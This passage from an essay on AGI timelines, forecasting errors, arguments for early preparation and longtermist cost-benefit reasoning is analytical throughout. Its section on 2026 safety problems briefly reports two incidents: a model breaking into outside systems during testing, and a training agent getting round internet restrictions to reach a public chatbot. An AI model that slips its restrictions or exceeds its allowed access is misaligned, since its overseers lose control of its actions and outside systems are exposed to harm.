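A single forecaster's estimates can span decades. In December 2025, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance only by 2085. The long tail makes sense if progress cannot continue at its present speed. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies have grown by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from the rest of the economy. At current growth rates, little will be left to take by about 2032. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress will depend on how fast people can build new factories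 and power stations, and the wait could be much longer.

### Arguments for later dates

The most common sceptical argument is that AI is improving quickly only at tasks whose results a program can check. In early 2025, many people hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would get better at everything else. According to 80,000 Hours, this mostly did not happen, and the models still struggled to book a flight.

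Models' performance now varies greatly between kinds of software task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's.

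Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research has many results that a program can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. New methods also tend to work outside the field they were invented for. Researchers originally developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel was answering, thinks the hard part is defining a measure that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work of making AGI.

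Patel's reply is more convincing for AI research than for other kinds of work. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, which many people with late forecasts never disputed might come soon. They doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything, because it would need data from fields outside AI. METR's findings give them no reason to drop that doubt.

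Another argument is that models do not learn on the job as a new employee does. In December 2025, Kokotajlo took this seriously, along with the related problem that models need far more examples than people do. But he doubted that AI must overcome either weakness before it can automate AI research. A company could collect lessons from all its working agents and retrain the model regularly.

Patel spent a year and a half arguing that models are less useful because they learn poorly, and still thinks that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but cannot replace a video editor. Yet Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI that is good at AI research could help find better ways of learning. Someone who thinks this feedback loop between AI and AI research is weak, as Erdil does, has no reason to expect the learning problem to be solved soon.

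Sceptics also expect a shortage of computing power to slow research. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Toby Ord that more than two-thirds of the gains from the first reasoning models came from running them for longer on each question. Companies could go from almost no reasoning time to a minute per question, but there are not enough chips to go to 100 minutes. The best reply is that the cost of any given ability falls very fast. In late 2024 OpenAI spent $4,500 a question to pass a difficult reasoning test, and a year later it matched that performance for $11 a question.

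Computing power might also explain part of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli notes that it did not do so for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. If experimental computing power grew at twice its usual rate, one model of AI progress implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

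Tadepalli also doubts the employees' reports. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up from AI as high as 12-fold by October 2026. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their computing power, to keep their AI models. Tadepalli infers a speed-up of about 1.3-fold from these answers.

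The objection to the 12-fold figure is strong, but 1.3 is probably too low. OpenAI's question compared its latest models with GPT-5.2, from late 2025, so the answers exclude any help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from AI, and that people are rightly cautious where mistakes are dangerous. These are good reasons to expect a long delay between an invention and its effects, but much weaker reasons to expect AGI itself to come late, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it.

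Customers have also adopted AI faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Finally, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. This is only weak evidence against early dates for AGI, because most forecasters, including those with early dates, did not expect large effects by now. Todd predicted in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". The evidence would become stronger if AI companies automated most of their research and the economy still hardly changed.

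### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Almost everybody had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Developments they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

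Todd forecast faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The largest forecasting error was about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

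Some of the forecasting misses are less impressive than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in late 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 did so almost immediately. But a commenter on the report points out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the earlier models had already solved three between them.

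Forecasters have also been too optimistic about some benchmarks. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the AI 2027 scenario had a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best result was 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the rest of *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of real progress with the scenario's. In February 2026 they estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast, so a year of progress in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. They raised the estimate to 75% in July, and by August the AI Futures Project was giving a range of 70 to 90%.

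Combining the measures into one percentage hides large differences between them. In September 2026 the leading company's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion *AI 2027* had predicted. But a critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that AI's speed-up of research, the measure that matters most to the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the speed-up was well behind, and attributed this mainly to having overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

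By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This reversal over nine months depends almost entirely on METR's estimate for one company. If Tadepalli is right that more computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the scenario's most important prediction may still be behind schedule.

The next clear test of these forecasts is Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define this prediction precisely enough to judge whether it comes true, and argues that it probably won't.

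These errors are a good reason to think the panel's dates for AGI are too late. People who repeatedly underestimate what AI will do next year have probably also underestimated what it will do by 2039. But the errors do not show how much earlier the dates should be. Todd expected FrontierMath to take a little over five years, and it took about one. Shrinking the panel's 24-year wait by the same factor would put AGI in about 2031, but FrontierMath consists of problems with checkable answers, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every kind of office work.

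Many of the errors also share a cause. Todd and others were unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often assumed a speed halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, they were wrong about several benchmarks at once. Those errors should count as one mistake about the speed of progress, not as several independent reasons to expect AGI soon.

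The record also does not justify simply adopting the earliest forecast. *AI 2027* was closer than most forecasts, but progress has been slower than it predicted on most measures, and its authors moved their medians later by years before moving them earlier again. It is reasonable to put the chance of AGI by 2039 well above the panel's 20%. But confidence that it will arrive in 2027 would require evidence that AI can learn work that has no checkable answers, and benchmark success is poor evidence of that.

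## What makes a future danger a present concern

Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both call it a present concern. But they may mean different things, and evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to the other.

### Four meanings of "present concern"

A danger can be a present concern because it exists, because people expect it soon, because preparation has to start now, or because early forms of the harm are already occurring. Examples from outside AI show that one of these can be true when others are not:

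- **It exists.** Laboratories in Russia and the United States still hold the smallpox virus, but nobody has caught the disease since 1978 and few people expect an outbreak in the next few years.
- **People expect it soon.** A hurricane will probably hit Florida within the next few years, but a family there can wait for the forecast before boarding up the windows.
- **Preparation has to start now.** Poverty in old age is forty years away for a worker of 25, but saving enough to avoid it is much easier for someone who starts early.
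- **Early forms of the harm are occurring.** The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed hundreds of people since 1997, most of whom caught it from birds. It has never spread easily between people and may never do so.

Arguments about AGI often go wrong by switching between meanings of "present concern." Preparation may be urgent even if AGI does not exist yet, and a company's brief loss of control over a model does not show that AGI is near.

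Whether AGI already exists depends largely on the definition. The other three meanings raise questions that evidence can do more to answer.

### When "long" timelines became short

Ordinary planning often reaches more than a decade ahead. A child who starts school this year will finish in about 2039, and governments approve power stations that will run even longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which made the later of the two main forecasts, gives AGI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039. Even on that forecast, a school system or an energy ministry could reasonably plan for AGI.

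In 2025 Toner argued that even "long" timelines had become short. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) describes the new debate. At one end, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. At the other end, many people known for their long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which counted as short in the old debate.

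People in the second group who opposed early preparation because AGI was at least thirty years away can no longer give that reason if they now expect it in fifteen. They need another reason to oppose it, such as that preparation takes little time or does not work.

A commenter on Toner's post objects that timelines have shortened mainly among people in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and they laughed. The commenter concedes that the physicists may not have known the latest models, but adds that people in tech may not know much physics.

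Many within AI research also had doubts. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But people who doubt that scaling will be enough can still think AGI might come soon, since developers may find other methods and have already added several since GPT-4. In any case, the argument for early preparation requires only a substantial chance that AGI will come soon.

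### The lead-time argument

The argument that preparation must start now, even if AGI is probably far off, has four premises:

1. Adequate preparation takes some number of years, L.
2. There is a real probability that AGI will arrive within L years.
3. Preparation that comes late is costly, or does much less good.
4. Early work is not wasted if AGI arrives later than feared.

L depends on the kind of preparation. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it. A research field takes longer. When Ord met the political scientist Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. International agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build could easily take longer still, so 13 years is a plausible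 value for L.

Preparations that take 13 years and begin today will finish in 2039. Even on the panel's forecast, they have a one-in-five chance of finishing too late. Ord compares a minister who ignores such odds to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

That one-in-five chance is not in itself a reason to start today, however. If preparation were useless until it was complete, starting now would do no good in the cases where AGI arrives before 2039. The benefit of starting now instead of later would come entirely from the cases where AGI arrives soon after 2039. The panel's forecast gives a rough idea of how common those are:

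| Preparation starts | Preparation finishes | Chance that AGI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2039 | 20% |
| 2031 | 2044 | About 29% |
| 2037 | 2050 | 40% |

The middle row assumes that the chance rises evenly between 2039 and 2050. A five-year delay adds about nine percentage points to the chance of being too late, and an eleven-year delay doubles that chance.

Most preparation is useful before it is complete. For example, a field with fifty trained researchers is better than one with none. This strengthens the case for starting now, because unfinished work could still help if AGI comes early. If the AI Futures Project's much earlier forecast is right, a 13-year preparation would probably finish too late, so quicker measures would matter more.

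The argument includes no threshold for what counts as a "real" probability. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, but its engineers thought the risk was nearer one in 100. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and suggests that rate as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten the whole species.

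The comparison with *Challenger* needs the chance of disaster, which is different from the one-in-five chance that AGI arrives by 2039. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance that, by 2050, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert puts it at 5% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 1% if it is slow. These are guesses about something without precedent, but even if they were a hundred times too high, the risk would be far above Price's limit.

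Price also considers the worry that this kind of reasoning would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a tiny chance of a vast disaster. The worry is fair in general but has little force here, because the experts' probabilities are not tiny.

### Objections to starting early

Early work may aim at the wrong systems. In 2016 Karnofsky thought the risks that worried him did not apply to the AI of that time, and safeguards designed for that year's game-playing programs might have been of little use for a chatbot. The same could happen again. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models, and that by 2035 the leading companies, the main source of chips and the politics of AI could all be different. Ord therefore recommends being less enthusiastic about plans that depend on the details of today's world.

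This is a good objection to spending heavily on safeguards for one particular model, but a weak one to training researchers or building institutions, which remain useful when the technology changes. Some early choices also limit later ones, so those who wait for the right system to appear may find that other people have already decided how to build and regulate it. And if AGI comes within a few years, it will probably descend from today's models, in which case work on those models addresses roughly the right kind of system.

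A second reason to delay is that waiting brings information. Someone who waited from 2016 to 2023 would have learned that language models were the most promising route to AGI. But Forethought's essay argues that the uncertainty about timing will probably last until AGI is almost here, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. The record since GPT-4 supports this, since forecasters have had nearly four years of new models to learn from and their dates for AGI still differ by decades.

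The value of waiting also depends on how long a measure takes to put in place. If a government could restrict access to a dangerous model within a week, it would lose little by waiting until it knew more about the model. But it cannot train a team of inspectors in a week. The lead-time argument therefore supports an early start only for measures that take a long time to prepare.

False alarms are a more serious problem, because the people who raise them can lose credibility. Ord expects this to happen in 2027, because so many newspapers reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2035, the people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence just when they need it.

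Price notes that hospitals accept false alarms. Emergency rooms treat many patients as possible heart attack cases, even though most turn out to be fine, because sending home the wrong patient would be much worse. The comparison is limited, because people keep going to hospital after a false alarm but may stop listening to a forecaster. A better reply is that the lead-time argument does not require anyone to name a year. On the panel's figures, AGI will probably not arrive by 2039, and someone who says so while asking for preparation will lose no credibility if it hasn't arrived by then.

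### The safety problems of 2026

Safety problems have already interrupted AI development. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had got into outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites concern over early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

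A month later, an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. The pause lasted until 1 October. Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, a decision covered in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

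OpenAI has changed its position on what should happen before training as well as before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries. It admits this is difficult for AI because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release.

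Longtermists fear AI that evades the people trying to control it, and an agent that gets past its internet restrictions has done this on a small scale. But the agent reached only a chatbot, and nothing OpenAI reported shows that it was trying to gain control of anything. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may exploit a gap in its restrictions simply because doing so helps it finish. OpenAI's staff also noticed the problem and stopped the work. That is reassuring only while people can still notice such problems, and in December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

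When AI companies express concern about their models, they may partly be advertising how powerful those models are. Stopping a training run or shelving a product costs them money, so it is better evidence of real concern than signing an open letter. But neither action is evidence about when AGI will arrive.

The panel also forecast the chance of a major AI-caused harm, meaning a single event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event occurs, there is a 50% chance it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance it happens by 2031. The experts' figures together imply an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031.

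The experts think a deadly or very expensive AI failure by 2035 is more likely than AGI by 2039. Forecasters most often expected such a failure to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Neither requires AGI, so both would be present concerns even if it never arrived. The survey closed on 10 June, before OpenAI's pauses, so the experts might give higher figures now.

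### Whether AGI distracts from present harms

Many critics accept that AI is dangerous now and object that talk of AGI distracts from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this objection and called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Müller and Spielkamp develop the charge in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They take long-term risks seriously, but argue that once people treat AGI as inevitable, they ask only how to make it safe and stop asking which AI systems they want and who should control them. They also reject calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future people, because no present violation of rights could outweigh the result.

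They add that extinction is a convenient risk for AI companies to discuss, because profits continue as long as AI stays under control and would no longer matter if everybody were dead. This argument was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now, since OpenAI has since lost weeks of training and a product launch to worries about control.

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of AI because people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this view, the world should build more data centres and let AGI find the answer. Here the promise of AGI draws attention away from a present problem, but somebody who fears AGI has no reason to want data centres sooner. AI Now replies that warnings about extinction also make AI sound all-powerful, and so encourage an arms race with China.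 That is plausible, but it is a different complaint from saying that the warnings distract people from present problems.

Price replies to *Nature* that people can care about both kinds of risk. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, make a similar point with the example of a chemical company. One executive worries about spills, and another worries that the whole business depends on carbon. A competent board would work on both problems, in proportion to how likely and serious each is. Unlike a board, public debate has no budget and nobody with the authority to divide one, so researchers have to test whether concern about one risk crowds out concern about the other.

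For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether these narratives draw attention away from immediate harms. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

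Each participant saw five news headlines with their opening lines, or none. Depending on the group, the headlines were about existential risks from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction charge is right, reading about existential risk should have made people less concerned about immediate harms.

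The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on the average rating. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What participants rated | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
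| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. The best evidence that they distracted people from immediate harm is a 0.42-point fall in that concern in the May experiment. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it.

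Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if they were picturing human extinction, and it suggests that the scales measure a general attitude better than a considered judgement.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise find that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. Present harms seem to hold the public's attention more easily than AGI does.

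These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction charge, in which a reader of alarming headlines forgets about bias and job losses. But they measured reactions to five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a legislature has limited time and must choose which bills to take up. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's press release only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

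The experiments did not study policymakers or funders, whom Müller and Spielkamp worry about most. The evidence on these groups is mostly about access and money. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people who worry about AGI have influence, but to show distraction, we would also need to know how the money and the senators' time would otherwise have been used. A foundation that had not funded AI safety might have spent the money on malaria rather than algorithmic bias.

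Sætra and Danaher think the two camps could cooperate on some measures, such as algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI, but doubt that everyone will want to. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, regards people who warn of extinction as latecomers who ignore the work of earlier critics. Even willing partners would sometimes have to choose between present and future dangers, because an inspector who spends a month testing whether a model can hack a bank cannot spend that month checking whether a hiring program discriminates.

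## Whether worry about AGI still depends on longtermism

The average person alive today can expect to live about another 40 years. Even the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which is among the later ones, implies roughly a 60% chance that AGI will arrive by 2065. If AGI could kill everyone, many of the victims would be people alive today, so people can object to that risk without accepting longtermism.

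### The danger to people now alive

Scott Alexander made this argument in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He thought effective altruists should introduce the danger from AI by saying that it "might kill you and everyone you know", instead of asking people, as they often did, to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, so the threat was near enough to describe this way. Alexander also thought the longtermist introduction would lead people to dispute whether anyone can affect the year 30,000, when the important question was whether AI is really so dangerous.

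The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022). He imagines that someone studying malaria bednets discovers a new parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now living. It would be hard to convince others that the discovery was real, but once they believed it, they would not need a philosophical reason to care. Yglesias thinks the controversy over AI risk is likewise about facts, not ethics.

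This is a convincing argument for worrying about AI, but a less convincing one for putting AI first. Yglesias reports an objection from the forecaster Eli Lifland that prioritising existential risk does require counting future people. Greaves and MacAskill's figures show why he might be right. In their example, spending a billion dollars lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If only the eight billion people alive today count, that saves 80,000 lives on average, or one for every $12,500. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so the same money spent on them would save about three times as many lives.

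However, those figures assumed that the risk was only 0.1% over the century. If it is 10%, as Ord estimated, and the money averts the same share of the risk, AI spending does about 30 times as much good as bednets, provided the catastrophe would happen while people alive today were still living. Concern for people alive today can therefore be enough to justify putting AI first, but only if a catastrophe is both near and likely.

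Yglesias answers Lifland by denying that most people face such a choice. He gives a tenth of his newsletter's subscription revenue to global health and sometimes writes about AI. Devoting all five of his weekly columns to AI would only bore his readers. That is a good answer for a columnist, but a foundation with a fixed budget does have to choose.

Longtermists reply to Alexander and Yglesias that longtermism concerns why a danger matters, not when it will arrive. A longtermist can fear a catastrophe next year mainly because of the centuries of life it would prevent. This difference in motive hardly matters in practice as long as concern for present people and concern for future people lead to the same actions. MacAskill, commenting on Alexander's post, called this overlap fragile and preferred to promote the goal itself. By analogy, people who give up beef for their health may eat more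 chicken, which doesn't serve the goal of protecting animals.

MacAskill expected similar problems if people worried about AI only because it might kill them. They might lose interest if progress slowed. They might ignore the danger that an AI that obeys its owners locks in bad values, since this could happen without killing anyone. Or they might decide that the benefits to themselves were worth the risk, and try to speed AI up.

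### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use to judge safety rules.

The method needs a price for reducing the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

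Shulman and Thornley's calculation has four steps:

1. **Estimate the risk.** They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade if the risk is constant. An American's own chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
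2. **Estimate what a programme would achieve.** They propose vaccines, better laboratory safety, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They think this would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. **Value the lives saved.** A cut of that size saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
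4. **Discount.** Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and the benefit comes ten years later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

Under deliberately cautious assumptions, the programme passes a cost-benefit test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. If the programme cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost, using the department's main estimate of the value of a life and a 3% discount rate.

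A simpler calculation starts with the US population of about 340 million. At $10 million per life, lowering a risk of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion to the United States alone. A $100 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 34,000.

### Doubts about the numbers

A sceptic can doubt that the risk is high or that spending would reduce it. The table combines the two doubts for the $100 billion programme.

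| Risk that everyone dies, without the programme | Share of that risk the programme must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 30% |

Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand, a hundredth of Ord's figure for AI, should still support the programme if it would remove 3% of that risk. If the risk is below about 0.003%, even a programme that eliminated it would not be worth the money. The argument therefore holds even for people who strongly doubt that a catastrophe will happen, but not for those who dismiss the possibility entirely.

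Doubt about whether the money would help is more damaging. Shulman and Thornley claim that if there were a huge number of worlds like ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this "a low bar" but offer no direct evidence that the programme clears it.

Their argument is stronger for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes. Since AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the programme, the whole programme could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing.

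On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 points. That is a tiny reduction, but the spending could also raise the risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers should be willing to take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity. Anyone who thinks the programme is as likely to do harm as good has no reason to support it, however large the danger.

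Pricing lives this way also has limits. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, roughly a hundred times what the country produces in a year. People could not pay that, so the method makes sense only for small changes in risk. The $100 billion programme costs about $300 per American, which is well within the range where the method works.

The case for longtermism may depend more on the danger from AI than worry about AI depends on longtermism. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that so many longtermists rely on this danger that doubts about it may weaken the wider case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health and climate change look relatively better.

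### How much the present should give up

Counting future people makes the benefit of preventing extinction so large that it justifies almost any cost. If there are 10¹⁴ future people and each life is valued at $10 million, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10¹⁸, about 300,000 times the figure for only Americans alive today.

Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it took such figures seriously. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a very small chance of causing extinction, and build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from everyone else, ready to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Citizens might also have to do without new cures for diseases.

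Voters would not keep a government that imposed policies most of them reject, and Shulman and Thornley think imposing such policies would also be clearly objectionable on moral grounds. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to ask governments only for policies that cost-benefit analysis supports, even in private lobbying, and to seek more only by persuading the public to care more about the future.

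They also argue that longtermists would lose little by this compromise, because the best measures pass the ordinary test and measures added later reduce risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance cuts the risk by half a percentage point. A second measure that halves the other chance then cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

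This argument is persuasive if research and monitoring can remove most of the danger. It is less persuasive for AI if the only reliable protection is to go without very capable systems for decades. People alive today would then give up enormous benefits, and a government guided by their willingness to pay might well refuse.

### Extinction and the death of nearly everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. The first war would leave about 80 million people, and Yglesias points out that a population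 of roughly that size is larger than the world had for most of human history.

For someone who counts only the present population, the second war is about 1% worse than the first. Opinion on this shifts easily. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

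How AI compares with other dangers depends on whether we consider only people alive today or humanity's whole future. Ord put the risk of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the risk that such a war would permanently destroy humanity's potential at only 0.1%. He put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. If a full-scale nuclear war would kill most people, as Shulman and Thornley assume, then AI is about twice as great a danger as nuclear war to people alive today, but a hundred times as great to humanity's future. People with either view can put AI first, but they would divide a budget between AI and nuclear weapons very differently.

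They would also disagree about refuges, large shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let voters decide. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

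### Whether delay is worth the lives it costs

The two moralities differ most over how long to wait before building superintelligence, and Nick Bostrom has analysed both sides.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took the view that the more good lives there are, the better. He calculated that if people could settle the stars of our galactic supercluster, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a long delay wastes a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future is a billion years long, waiting ten million years loses 1% of it.

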